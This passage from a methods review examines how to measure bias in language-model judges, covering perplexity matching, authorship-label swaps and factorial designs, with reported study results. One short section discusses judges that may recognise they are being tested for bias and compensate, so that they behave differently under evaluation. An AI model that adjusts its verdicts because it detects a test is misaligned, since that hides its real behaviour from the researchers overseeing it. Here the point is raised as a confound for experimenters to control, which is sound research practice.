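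For the perplexity test, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs of all twelve models into four equal groups for each judge, from most to least predictable, and recomputed the ratio within each group. They could include only the nine judges with open weights. The first column of figures below is a plain average of those judges' separate ratios over all outputs. Pombal and colleagues calculated the second column for all nine judges together, so the two are only roughly comparable. The last two columns split each judge's own outputs by whether the judge, when asked, said it had written them.

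| Benchmark | All outputs | Most predictable quarter (95% interval) | Judge recognized its output | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Pombal and colleagues take the ratios of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench as evidence that controlling for perplexity does not remove self-preference. The LiveCodeBench ratio supports this, but the HealthBench ratio is so close to 1 that it hardly matters, and these nine judges had little self-preference there to begin with. On IFEval, the ratio in the most predictable quarter is compatible with no self-preference, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

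Results from the other three quarters are inconclusive because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into them. In the third quarter of LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.17. Even in the most predictable quarter, the texts are only loosely matched on perplexity. A judge's own outputs make up a twelfth of the total, so if nearly all of them fall into that quarter, they fill about a third of it, and probably the most predictable third. The judge's own texts may still be more predictable than the texts they are compared with. Narrower bins would match the texts more closely but leave fewer in each bin.

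The split by self-recognition looks more impressive, at least for code. Judges were more lenient than average toward their own code when they recognized it and stricter than average when they didn't. But the judges sorted the outputs themselves, and the code they recognized may also be more predictable or longer. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs to 5.32 for the longest, so length clearly matters. Pombal and colleagues examined length, perplexity and recognition separately, so their results don't show whether recognition makes a difference at equal perplexity.

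### A preference for English

If judges favor predictable text, perplexity should also explain biases unrelated to who wrote it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language bias. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They were told to ignore the language, but most still leaned toward English when the question was in English.

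This study measured perplexity more carefully than the others did. A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To avoid this, the researchers collected the judge's own reply to the question, had GPT-4.1 fit each answer into the phrasing of that reply, and computed perplexity only over the words that gave the answer.

Judges tended to favor the more predictable answer, but the correlation between their preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for only 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, still leaned toward English over Chinese.

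To measure what perplexity did not explain, Zhou and colleagues fitted one regression with perplexity alone and another that added the language of the answers. Adding language improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They acknowledge that some mismatch in phrasing remained, which may have led them to underestimate the contribution of perplexity and overestimate that of language. Matching has the same problem. If the perplexity measurements are noisy, two texts with the same measured perplexity may still differ in how predictable they are to the judge, and this difference may account for some of the remaining preference.

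### Changing perplexity in search results

Matching finds texts that are already equally predictable. *Perplexity Trap* instead varied predictability by having Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and lower temperatures produced more predictable text. Since a model wrote every version, authorship couldn't explain any difference between them.

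ANCE, one of the neural rankers from Dai and colleagues' experiments on source bias, gave higher relevance scores to the versions written at lower temperatures. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested. But these correlations are between averages for each temperature, which hide most of the variation between passages. Across about 57.6 million individual query-passage pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 for five rankers.

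The two results are compatible. Perplexity explains only about a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores because most of that variation comes from whether passages answer the query. Perplexity can still be enough to determine whether a passage or its rewrite ranks higher.

*Perplexity Trap* also has an estimate of the causal effect for human and rewritten passages, using a method called instrumental variables. One regression predicts a passage's perplexity from its source alone, human or model, and a second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, this comes down to a ratio:

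> effect = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) ÷ (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

The numerator is the whole gap in scores between rewrites and originals, so the method attributes all of it to perplexity. If the rewriter also shortened the passages or corrected errors, the method would count the benefit of those changes as an effect of perplexity. The calculation therefore assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity, which is what the familiarity hypothesis claims. The estimates were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, for 16 of the 18 combinations of ranker and collection, and statistically significant for 10.

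The experimenters then tried to remove the bias by estimating the effect of perplexity on one collection and subtracting it from every score. For the ranker TAS-B, the relative difference between human and rewritten passages went from −73 to −37 on a biomedical collection, which still favors the rewrites. On a collection of scientific papers, where there had been almost no bias, the difference went from −2 to +23, which favors the human passages. If perplexity had the same effect everywhere, a single correction should have worked better.

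Xion and Nejdl objected that the perplexities came from BERT, a general language model, and not from the rankers themselves. They reattached a word-prediction layer to the trained rankers and used them to compute perplexity. This perplexity agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance, and they found no consistent relationship between it and the rankers' preferences. Their result fits the view that a ranker picks up its preference from its training data, although the added layer may be a poor measure of what a ranker finds predictable, because rankers are no longer trained to predict words.

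### What matching leaves out

The hardest requirement is having enough human and machine texts with the same perplexity. Pombal and colleagues compared a judge's own outputs with those of other models, and three of the four groups in their test were nearly empty. Human texts may be even harder to match, because human and model prose probably differ more in perplexity than the outputs of two models do. If only 10 percent of the texts can be matched, the result applies only to that 10 percent.

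Those texts are also likely to be unusual. A human text that is very predictable to a model may be full of stock phrases, cover a routine subject or be so widely copied that it appeared many times in the model's training data. A machine text that is as surprising as typical human writing may have been generated at a high temperature or contain mistakes. A judge's preference for the boilerplate over the garbled machine text isn't evidence that it treats ordinary human and machine writing fairly. Matching on topic and quality as well would help, but each added requirement leaves fewer pairs.

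Even with perfect overlap, matching removes part of what an experiment on style is trying to measure. Smooth, conventional wording is a large part of model style, and it is also what lowers perplexity:

> style → perplexity → verdict

Suppose a judge chooses the machine text 80 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when the two texts have equal perplexity. The 60 percent figure helps test whether the judge responds to anything besides predictability. But people who write their own text still face a judge that chooses the machine text 80 percent of the time. It would also be wrong to call the 60 percent figure "the bias after controlling for style", because two equally predictable texts can still differ in length, format and tone.

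Many commonly used judges are closed models whose developers don't provide the probabilities needed to compute a text's perplexity. For this reason, the perplexity tests left out the judges with the strongest self-preference, GPT-4 in Wataoka and colleagues' study and GPT-5 in Pombal and colleagues'. An experimenter can use an open model's perplexity as a substitute. Huang and colleagues' results give this some support, since the machine-written passages in their collections had lower average perplexity than the human ones under both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. But the two models' perplexities could still differ on individual texts, and matching depends on those. Experimenters can check the substitute by running the test twice on an open judge, once with the judge's own perplexities and once with the substitute's, and comparing the results.

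## Changing or withholding the authorship label

In all the designs so far, the judge saw unlabeled texts, and the experimenter changed or matched the texts. A label swap keeps the text fixed and changes only the stated author.

1. Collect texts that people and models wrote for the same tasks.
2. Write labels that differ only in the author they name, and put them in the same place in the prompt.
3. Show the judge each text with no label, with a true label and with a false one, each time in a new conversation.
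4. Compare the verdicts on the same text.

For a model's text that the judge scores alone, each pair of conditions has its own use.

| Conditions compared | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| "AI" label and no label | What a writer gains or loses by disclosing that a model wrote the text |
| "Human" label and no label | What a writer gains or loses by passing the text off as human |
| "Human" label and "AI" label | The effect of the author named, with a label present both times |

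In the notation used earlier, the last comparison is

V(c, s, t, human) − V(c, s, t, AI)

The judge reads exactly the same text in both conditions, so content, style and other traces cannot explain the difference between its judgments. Only the label and random variation between calls can. The text can still influence how much the label matters, so the result is an average over the texts in the experiment and may not hold for others.

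The unlabeled condition isn't fully neutral, because a judge may guess the author from the text or treat a missing name as a bad sign. A comparison between two labels is therefore usually easier to interpret than one between a label and no label.

### Literary passages with the names swapped

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran all three conditions on literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger ninety-nine times, each in a different style. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same thirty styles. For each style, the judge saw both versions and picked the one that matched it better.

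The blind condition labeled the versions only A and B. In the correct condition, the labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The reversed condition swapped these two labels. Thirteen models made 3,488 choices, and 556 people made 2,780. A second experiment used fourteen models as both writers and judges, with 17,596 choices. The percentages are the share of choices that went to the model's version.

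| Condition | 13 models, GPT-4's texts | People, GPT-4's texts | 14 models, texts by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 49.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Correct labels | 29.8 | 47.8 | 39.9 |
| Reversed labels | 64.1 | 61.5 | 65.7 |

Swapping the labels shifted choices toward the text labeled as human, by 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for the people. All thirteen models favored the human-labeled text, but the size of the effect varied a lot. It was smallest for Llama 4 Maverick and largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

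The 34.3 points combine the effects of two label changes, because the swap relabels both texts. The log-odds of choosing the model's version are −0.86 with correct labels and +0.58 with reversed ones. The midpoint, −0.14, corresponds to a 46.5 percent chance of being chosen, close to the blind rate of 49.4. So the two labelings shifted the choice about equally far from the blind rate, in opposite directions.

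This effect runs against AI favoritism. With correct labels, the models chose the human text 70 percent of the time. In the second experiment, they slightly favored model text without labels and clearly favored human text with correct ones, so running only the labeled condition would have missed the preference for model text. Many of these researchers recommend removing labels, which protects writers who disclose that they used AI but doesn't help the human sellers in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, which had no labels.

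One of the original labels named a celebrated author, Queneau, and the other named a product, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with two other pairs of labels. One pair favored the machine ("written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human"), and the other was symmetrical ("AI-authored" against "Human-authored"). They report the same pattern at a comparable size both times, so Queneau's fame is unlikely to have produced the effect. However, the word "human" alone may still imply things about a text besides its origin.

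They also compared the two sets of texts on length, sentence structure, word length and vocabulary. GPT-4 used a more varied vocabulary in 26 of the 30 styles. This could affect which version a judge prefers, but it can't explain a change in preference when the labels are swapped, because the vocabulary stays the same.

One exercise asks for a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here the letter e. Anyone can check the rule, and GPT-4's attempt contains nine e's. The models chose it in 11 of 38 trials when it had its true label and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. People chose it less often under the false label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 under the true one. The numbers are small, but the false label apparently didn't help the text with readers who could see that it broke the rule. Language models are known to be bad at counting letters, so they had less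 evidence to weigh against the label.

The models also gave a short reason for each choice, and these reasons changed with the labels. In the science fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the passage was correctly labeled and called them excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. Since the models wrote each reason after choosing, the reasons are better evidence of how a model justifies its choice than of how it made it. In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5 percent of 5,846 matched comparisons.

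### The same document under another filename

Popov tested filenames, a label that texts often have anyway. The test used four pieces of Popov's own writing, none previously online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an economics exam question and a section of a book. Each piece had six filenames, one plain and five that added "from" and a name (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, which produced 10,944 scores and cost about $36.

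Popov published the results as preregistered contrasts between groups of filenames. Readers can calculate each name's average effect, relative to the plain filename, from those contrasts.

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own family | Other two families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

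These differences are small on a ten-point scale. A person's name raised the score with all three judges. The judges showed no consistent preference for their own family's name. Sol and Sonnet gave it slightly lower scores than the rivals' names, and Argon gave it slightly higher ones.

Sonnet seems to have preferred documents labeled with any name to those with only a plain filename. In Popov's table, it gave the AI names and the human name, Sergey, the same bonus, about 0.25. Popov concludes that Sonnet prefers documents labeled as AI-written to those labeled as human, because the AI names scored 0.12 higher than the average of Sergey and the plain filename. That conclusion depends on counting the plain filename as a human label, which lowered the human average.

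The effects on some single documents were also much larger than the averages. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, but it scored the book section 0.56 lower, the chess overview 0.49 lower and the assignment 0.09 lower. Changing the filename moved Sonnet's average score for the book section by as much as 0.85 points, or 44 percent of the gap between the documents it scored highest and lowest.

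This variation limits what can be concluded from four documents. Popov gives a standard error of 0.02 for Sonnet's average response to its own name, which is small because 152 repetitions give a precise estimate of the effect on these four documents. If the four are treated as a sample of documents in general, the spread between them gives a standard error of about 0.30. Reducing that error would take more documents rather than more repetitions.

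Popov's second experiment used more documents, this time written by models. One model from each of the three families wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, for a total of 90 academic texts, essays and reports. Popov added two filenames, one containing the name Catherine and one ending in "v2", and each judge scored every combination 12 times. All three judges now scored the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under people's names. On the human documents, the same difference is −0.15 for Sol, −0.22 for Argon and almost exactly zero for Sonnet.

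Each judge also scored its own family's texts slightly higher under its own family's name than under rivals' names. The difference was 0.02 points for Sol, 0.02 for Sonnet (too small to distinguish from zero) and 0.16 for Argon. For these three judges, self-preference or its opposite came mostly from something in the text. Under the plain filename, Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from the judge's general strictness and the writer's general appeal. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 higher than expected, and Sonnet scored its own 0.28 lower.

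Popov then split each label effect into a part that was the same for every document and a part that varied. On the model-written texts, the constant part accounted for 64 percent of the label-related variance for Sol and 63 percent for Argon, but only 18 percent for Sonnet. The shares were similar for the four human documents. Subtracting the average label effect could therefore correct a fair amount of Sol's label bias but very little of Sonnet's.

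### How the file reaches the judge

Popov reached the models through OpenRouter, which removes the names of uploaded files, so Popov put the filename and the text in the prompt. To test whether this mattered, Popov gave Sonnet 5.5 the exam answer in two other ways, both through a Claude Opus model that started separate copies of Sonnet.

| Delivery | Plain filename | Filename with "Claude" | Difference |
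|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| Text in the prompt, through Opus | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| Uploaded file, through Opus | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

The same judge, document and label produced a large bonus, no effect and a penalty across different setups, and scores moved by up to two points. The setups differed in the model's instructions and tools as well as in how the label was delivered, so this exploratory check of one judge and one document can't show which of these mattered. It is still a good reason to test a label in the exact form in which a deployed judge will receive it.

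### Why the direction changes from study to study

Authorship labels lead evaluators to favor people in some studies and one AI company over another in others. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because some labels name a category, such as "human" or "AI", and others name a brand.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested how model names affect which posts models prefer. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words on each of ten topics, then chose the best of the three posts on each topic. They chose without names, with the true names and with the names rotated in two ways, so every post appeared under every name. The name Claude raised a post's chances of being chosen, and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude chose its own posts 46.7 percent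 of the time without names, 60 percent under its own name and 18.5 percent under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3 percent of the time without names and 11.3 percent under its own name.

Saraf and colleagues write that the judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own. But the figures they cite, Gemini's choices of posts labeled Claude and Claude's choices of posts labeled ChatGPT, don't support this. A difference in reputation between the brands fits the results better, and it explains why Gemini came to disfavor its own posts. The swings of up to 50 points come from only ten topics, though, and Popov's results show that label effects can vary a lot between documents. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids naming brands by telling the judge only whether a text is its own or another's.

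The direction is much more consistent with plain categories. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated how far they trusted answers to health questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. All eight rated the same answer higher when it was labeled "Human Authored" than when it was labeled "AI-Generated", and most of the differences were statistically significant. Forty people without medical training showed the same pattern, with average ratings of 3.80 for the human label and 3.67 for the AI label. Yet averaged over both labels, the models trusted GPT-4o's answers more than those of health professionals, so the same judges can prefer AI-written text and still penalize the AI label.

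Genre affects the size of the effect more than its direction. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people, and added a sentence attributing each text to a human or a model. In one condition, the first text had the human label and the second had the model label. In the other, the labels were swapped. The table shows how often the judge chose the first text.

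| Judge | Texts | First text labeled human (%) | First text labeled LLM (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Explanations | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 83 | 61 | 22 |

The human label helped in all four rows, and more for stories. A difference of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts out of 100, so the first two rows are weak evidence on their own. Net figures can also understate how many verdicts changed. If the label swap moved ten verdicts toward the human label and six away, sixteen verdicts would have changed, but the difference would be only 4 points.

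Some judges on some tasks barely respond to labels. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than models' judgments, while Haverals and Martin found the reverse for literary style. Spotting a fallacy has a clearer right answer than judging style, so labels may have less influence on it.

These results suggest that models usually favor a text labeled as human over the same text labeled as AI, and that the exceptions mostly involve brands, single documents or comparisons with an unlabeled file. They don't establish a general bias toward humans, because the same models may still prefer AI-written text when it has no label.

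### What a label implies besides the author

A label can change several of a judge's expectations about a text at once. "Written by a human" may imply effort, experience and someone who can answer for mistakes, while "Generated by a large language model" may imply speed, fluency and invented facts. A brand name adds a reputation for quality. Swapping labels therefore measures the combined effect of these associations. Similarly, the names Bertrand and Mullainathan used could have suggested social class as well as race.

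Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) described this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a survey question are information equivalent if they differ in the fact under study and leave respondents' other beliefs the same. Many versions don't meet this condition. Telling respondents that a country is a democracy, for example, also changes their beliefs about where it is, so democracy may explain little of any change in their answers.

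Marioriyad and colleagues provide evidence that judges respond to several of these implications. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 62 percent of the time when its label named a human expert and the other's named an unknown source, and 44 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. The difference was 18 points, compared with 7 when the label named an ordinary human author instead of an expert. Dates made a larger difference of 30 points. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72 percent of the time when its label gave the year 2025 and the other's gave 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the dates were swapped.

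The date effect may distort measurements of the author effect. A text labeled as written by a language model must be recent, whereas one labeled as human-written could be from any time. If a judge prefers recent texts, the implied date gives the AI label a small advantage, and the measured preference for the human label understates how much the judge favors human authorship itself. Giving both texts the same date would remove this difference.

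Expected quality is the hardest implication to remove, because using it may be reasonable. Suppose a judge estimates the quality of a text by combining its own reading of the text, r, with the quality it expects from that kind of author, m:

> estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × m

Here w is the weight the judge gives its own reading. The label effect is (1 − w) times the difference in expected quality. If the judge expects 7 out of 10 from people and 6 from models, the label is worth 0.2 points when w is 0.8 and 0.5 points when w is 0.5. This simple formula predicts larger label effects for texts that are hard to assess, which fits the results for stories in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment and the models' trouble with the lipogram. Whether the effect counts as a bias depends on whether the expectation is accurate. An employer might want a judge to use a true label that predicts quality, but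 probably not one that anybody can fake.

Dafoe and colleagues also tested ways to restore equivalence. Stating background details in the question helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with the rest. For a label swap, this means writing labels that give both authors the same date, expertise and amount of checking, and differ only in whether the author is a person or a model. The experimenter can then use a placebo test to check whether the labels still imply other differences. In a separate conversation, the judge sees the label and estimates things the experimenter meant to hold fixed, such as how long the author worked on the text. If the estimates differ between labels, the labels still imply differences beyond whether the author is a person or a model.

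A label can also imply national origin. According to Popov, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that models were biased against sources labeled as Chinese. Popov used the name Chen to test for a similar bias. Documents under the name Chen scored about 0.05 points below those under Sergey with Sonnet and Argon, and the same with Sol. On single documents, Argon's difference ranged from 0.35 points against Chen to 0.24 in Chen's favor. However, a surname in a filename is a weak signal of origin, so these results don't rule out a larger effect from a label that names a country.

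### Checking that the judge believes the label

If a judge ignores a false label because the text obviously came from someone else, the experiment will understate the effect of believable labels. Haverals and Martin's materials carry this risk because *Exercises in Style* is a well-known book that may have been in the models' training data. An AI label on Wright's translation would then look like a mistake. Among the human participants, only 8.3 percent had read the book, and excluding everyone who had heard of it didn't change the conclusion. Popov avoided the problem by using unpublished documents.

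If models partly disbelieve false labels, those labels should move their verdicts less than true ones do. In Haverals and Martin's first experiment, correct labels moved the models' choices 19.6 points from the blind rate, and reversed labels moved them 14.7 points the other way. In the second experiment, correct labels moved choices 14.6 points and reversed labels 11.2. Both results fit partial disbelief, but the gap in the first experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

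A more direct check is to show the judge the labeled text in a separate conversation and ask who wrote it and how confident it is. If the judge names the labeled author when the label is true but not when it is false, the false labels have failed to convince it. The same question would show whether the judge noticed the label and read it as intended. A filename such as "Document from Claude" could mean that Claude wrote the document, or only that Claude sent it or converted the file.

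Attention and a judge's stated reasons are less useful evidence of a label's influence. Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different parts of its input, and found more attention per word fragment on the label than on the answer. But a meaningless placeholder in the label's position drew the most attention, so attention doesn't show that the judge believed a label or relied on it. The models were also least certain of their ratings under the AI label, while the placeholder and the human label gave similar results, which suggests that the word "AI" matters and not just the presence of a label. None of the judges' explanations that Marioriyad and colleagues collected mentioned the labels, even though the labels had changed the verdicts.

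### Checking whether the judge guesses the aim

People who see the same text under two labels may realize that the experiment is about labels and try to look fair. Haverals and Martin therefore put each participant in only one condition and did not mention AI to the blind group. Sun and colleagues showed people both kinds of label but never the same answer twice. With models, starting a new conversation for each trial removes any memory of the other conditions, so researchers can test the same model in all of them.

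A single prompt can still reveal the aim. Two passages side by side, one labeled human and the other AI, look like a test of bias, and a model trained to be impartial may compensate. A judge could also give the answer the experimenter seems to expect, which would exaggerate the effect. Scoring one text at a time with the label in a filename is less conspicuous. Popov's "v2" filename also helps, because the author's name is no longer the only thing that changes.

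The experimenter can also test whether the judge guesses the study's purpose by giving a fresh copy of it the full prompt and asking what the study is trying to find out. If many answers mention authorship bias, the experimenter should make the label less prominent or rerun the experiment with a prompt that hides its purpose better. If the label effect is the same in the obvious and disguised versions, it is unlikely to come from the judge guessing the purpose. The disguised version is especially worth running when a judge shows no label effect, because a judge that recognizes the test and corrects for it would give the same results as one that ignores labels.

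## Crossing label and authorship in one factorial experiment

A label swap measures how much a label changes a judge's verdict on the texts in the experiment. People wrote all the texts in Marioriyad and colleagues' study and in the first of Popov's studies, so neither study measures the label's effect on machine text. That effect could be larger, for example if the judge gives an "AI" label more weight when the style also suggests AI.

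Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, replaced only the AI-use statement in 150 conference submissions. Each of their six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. But none of the submissions had originally reported using no AI, so the experiment can't show whether the same statement would lower ratings more or less for a paper written without AI. Comparing separate studies of human and machine texts doesn't help much either, because the studies usually also differ in judges, prompts and tasks.

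A factorial experiment presents both human-written and AI-written texts under both human and AI labels, with the same judges and the same prompt. In this invented example, a judge scores texts from 0 to 10.

| Text written by | Labeled "human" | Labeled "AI" | Gain from the "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| A model | 7.3 | 6.5 | 0.8 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Swapping labels only on human texts would show the 0.2 gain but miss the interaction. Comparing only truthfully labeled texts would be more misleading, because the human text scores 6.4 and the model's 6.5, which suggests that the judge treats people and models alike. When both texts have the "human" label, the judge scores the model's text 0.9 points higher. The interaction matters for disclosure rules, because a writer who admits to using a model here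 loses 0.8 points, four times as much as a person whose text is wrongly labeled as AI.

Pairwise choices need two extra conditions, one with both texts labeled "human" and one with both labeled "AI". Haverals and Martin's label swap gives only the sum of the label's effects on the two texts. If the label affects both texts equally, its effects cancel in the added conditions, and the judge will choose the model's text equally often in each. Any difference in the log-odds of that choice is the interaction between label and authorship. The sum and this difference together give the label's effect on each text.

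### The eight cells

The full design has three factors with two levels each: style (human or model), true authorship (whether a person or a model supplied the content) and label. Each item needs four versions of the text, and the judge sees each version under both labels, which makes eight cells.

| Style | Content from | How to build the text | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A person | Collect an old text, then rewrite it into model style and back | The second rewrite may not restore the human style |
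| Model | A person | Have a model rewrite the human text | The rewriter may sharpen or correct the content |
| Model | A model | Generate a text, then rewrite it into human style and back | It depends on the quality of the version below |
| Human | A model | Have a model rewrite the generated text | Rewriters tend to remove only part of the model style |

The last version is the hardest to build. The two originals go through the rewriter twice so that all four texts carry its marks.

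Labels are easy to add, but two of the versions have no plainly true label. A person's ideas in a model's words, for example, are neither "written by a human" nor "written by an AI" in the ordinary sense. A judge is also likely to doubt a "human" label on a text in strong model style, so it is especially important to check whether the judge believes the label in that case.

The eight averages give seven effects.

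| Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Style | Does the judge score model style higher, averaged over authors and labels? |
| True authorship | Does it score a model's content higher, averaged over styles and labels? |
| Label | Does it score the same text higher under one label than the other? |
| Style × authorship | Does model style help a model's content more than a person's? |
| Style × label | Does the label matter more for text that reads like a model's? |
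| Authorship × label | Does the label matter more when a model supplied the content? |
| All three | Does the style × label interaction depend on who supplied the content? |

The first three are main effects. Each is the average of four cells minus the average of the other four, so every score contributes to all three estimates. Three separate experiments with the same total number of scores would estimate each effect from only a third of the data and could not estimate the interactions.

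Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure it. A label that raises two texts' log-odds of being chosen by the same amount can raise their probabilities by different numbers of percentage points. Scores have a similar problem near their maximum, where a judge has little room to raise them further. Experimenters should choose the scale for their analysis before they see the results.

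Some studies of human raters already report the effect of the label separately from that of the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people read texts written by people or by a model, labeled as either human or AI. They rated the model's texts higher on cognitive empathy, 4.17 against 3.50, while the effect of the label and its interaction with authorship were both too small to detect. *Label Over Logic?* found an interaction between the label and the quality of the argument. Its human participants rated fallacious arguments lower, but the penalty was much smaller when the source label named a human, or a human together with an AI. An experiment on sound arguments alone would have missed this.

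### Labels on original and rewritten passages

An older experiment crosses style with label. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, asked three models to answer questions from search results and cite the passages they used. Only one passage per question contained the answer. Llama 3 rewrote the passages without adding or removing information, so the content still came from the original text.

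When the relevant passage was an original, the irrelevant ones were rewrites, and vice versa. The models saw no labels, true labels or swapped labels. The table gives citation precision on 500 questions, which is the percentage of a model's citations that pointed to the relevant passage.

| Model | Relevant passage | It is labeled human | It is labeled LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 66.1 | 60.3 | 5.8 |
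| GPT-4 | Rewritten | 65.9 | 59.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 59.9 | 44.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten | 57.2 | 45.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 53.4 | 44.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Rewritten | 52.7 | 42.1 | 10.6 |

The human label helped the relevant passage in all six rows, and by nearly the same amount for both versions. The interactions between label and authorship are 0.4, −3.3 and 1.2 points, with no consistent sign. Because the irrelevant passages always had the opposite label, each difference measures the effect of swapping the labels on the relevant and irrelevant passages, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

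Abolghasemi and colleagues call the rewritten passages LLM-written, but in the eight-cell design these passages have a person's content in a model's style. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a label has a different effect when a model chose the ideas.

### Selections from a fixed pool

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues varied authorship and label but kept the wording the same, so they didn't need to rewrite the texts.

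The experiment started with a pool of 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, each made 30 selections, for a total of 300. For each selection, a model chose the 20 constraints it considered most useful for writing one story. No model wrote a story, so the only clue to a selection's author is which constraints it contains.

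Those choices can often be traced to the model that made them. A simple classifier compared each selection with the five most similar ones and named the right model 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Its accuracy varied widely by model. It correctly identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of Mistral Large 3's. Mistral Large 3's selections overlapped with one another hardly more than random ones would.

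The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, three times each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on each other (dimensionality) and whether the story would be worth telling (tellability). Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. The gaps ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

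### Separating severity from preference

A raw gap of this kind reflects both the judge's preference and the quality of the selections. Comparisons across judges also reflect severity, meaning how harshly a judge scores overall. Leysen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a set of papers an average of 8.08 out of 10, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same papers 3.95. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale among 12 judges whose correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

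To separate these influences, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

> score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + selection + error

- β₀ is the overall average.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if not, so β_S is the self-preference.
- The judge term is that judge's severity, a constant added to all its scores.
- The selector term is the general quality of one model's selections.
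- The selection term is the quality of one particular selection, which every score for it shares.
- The error is whatever remains, including random variation between calls.

The last three terms before the error are random intercepts. The model treats them as draws from a bell curve and pulls extreme estimates toward the average.

Educational testing has a related tool, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to judges of summaries. For two neighboring scores c and c + 1,

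> log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the text − severity of the judge − difficulty of the dimension − threshold for that step

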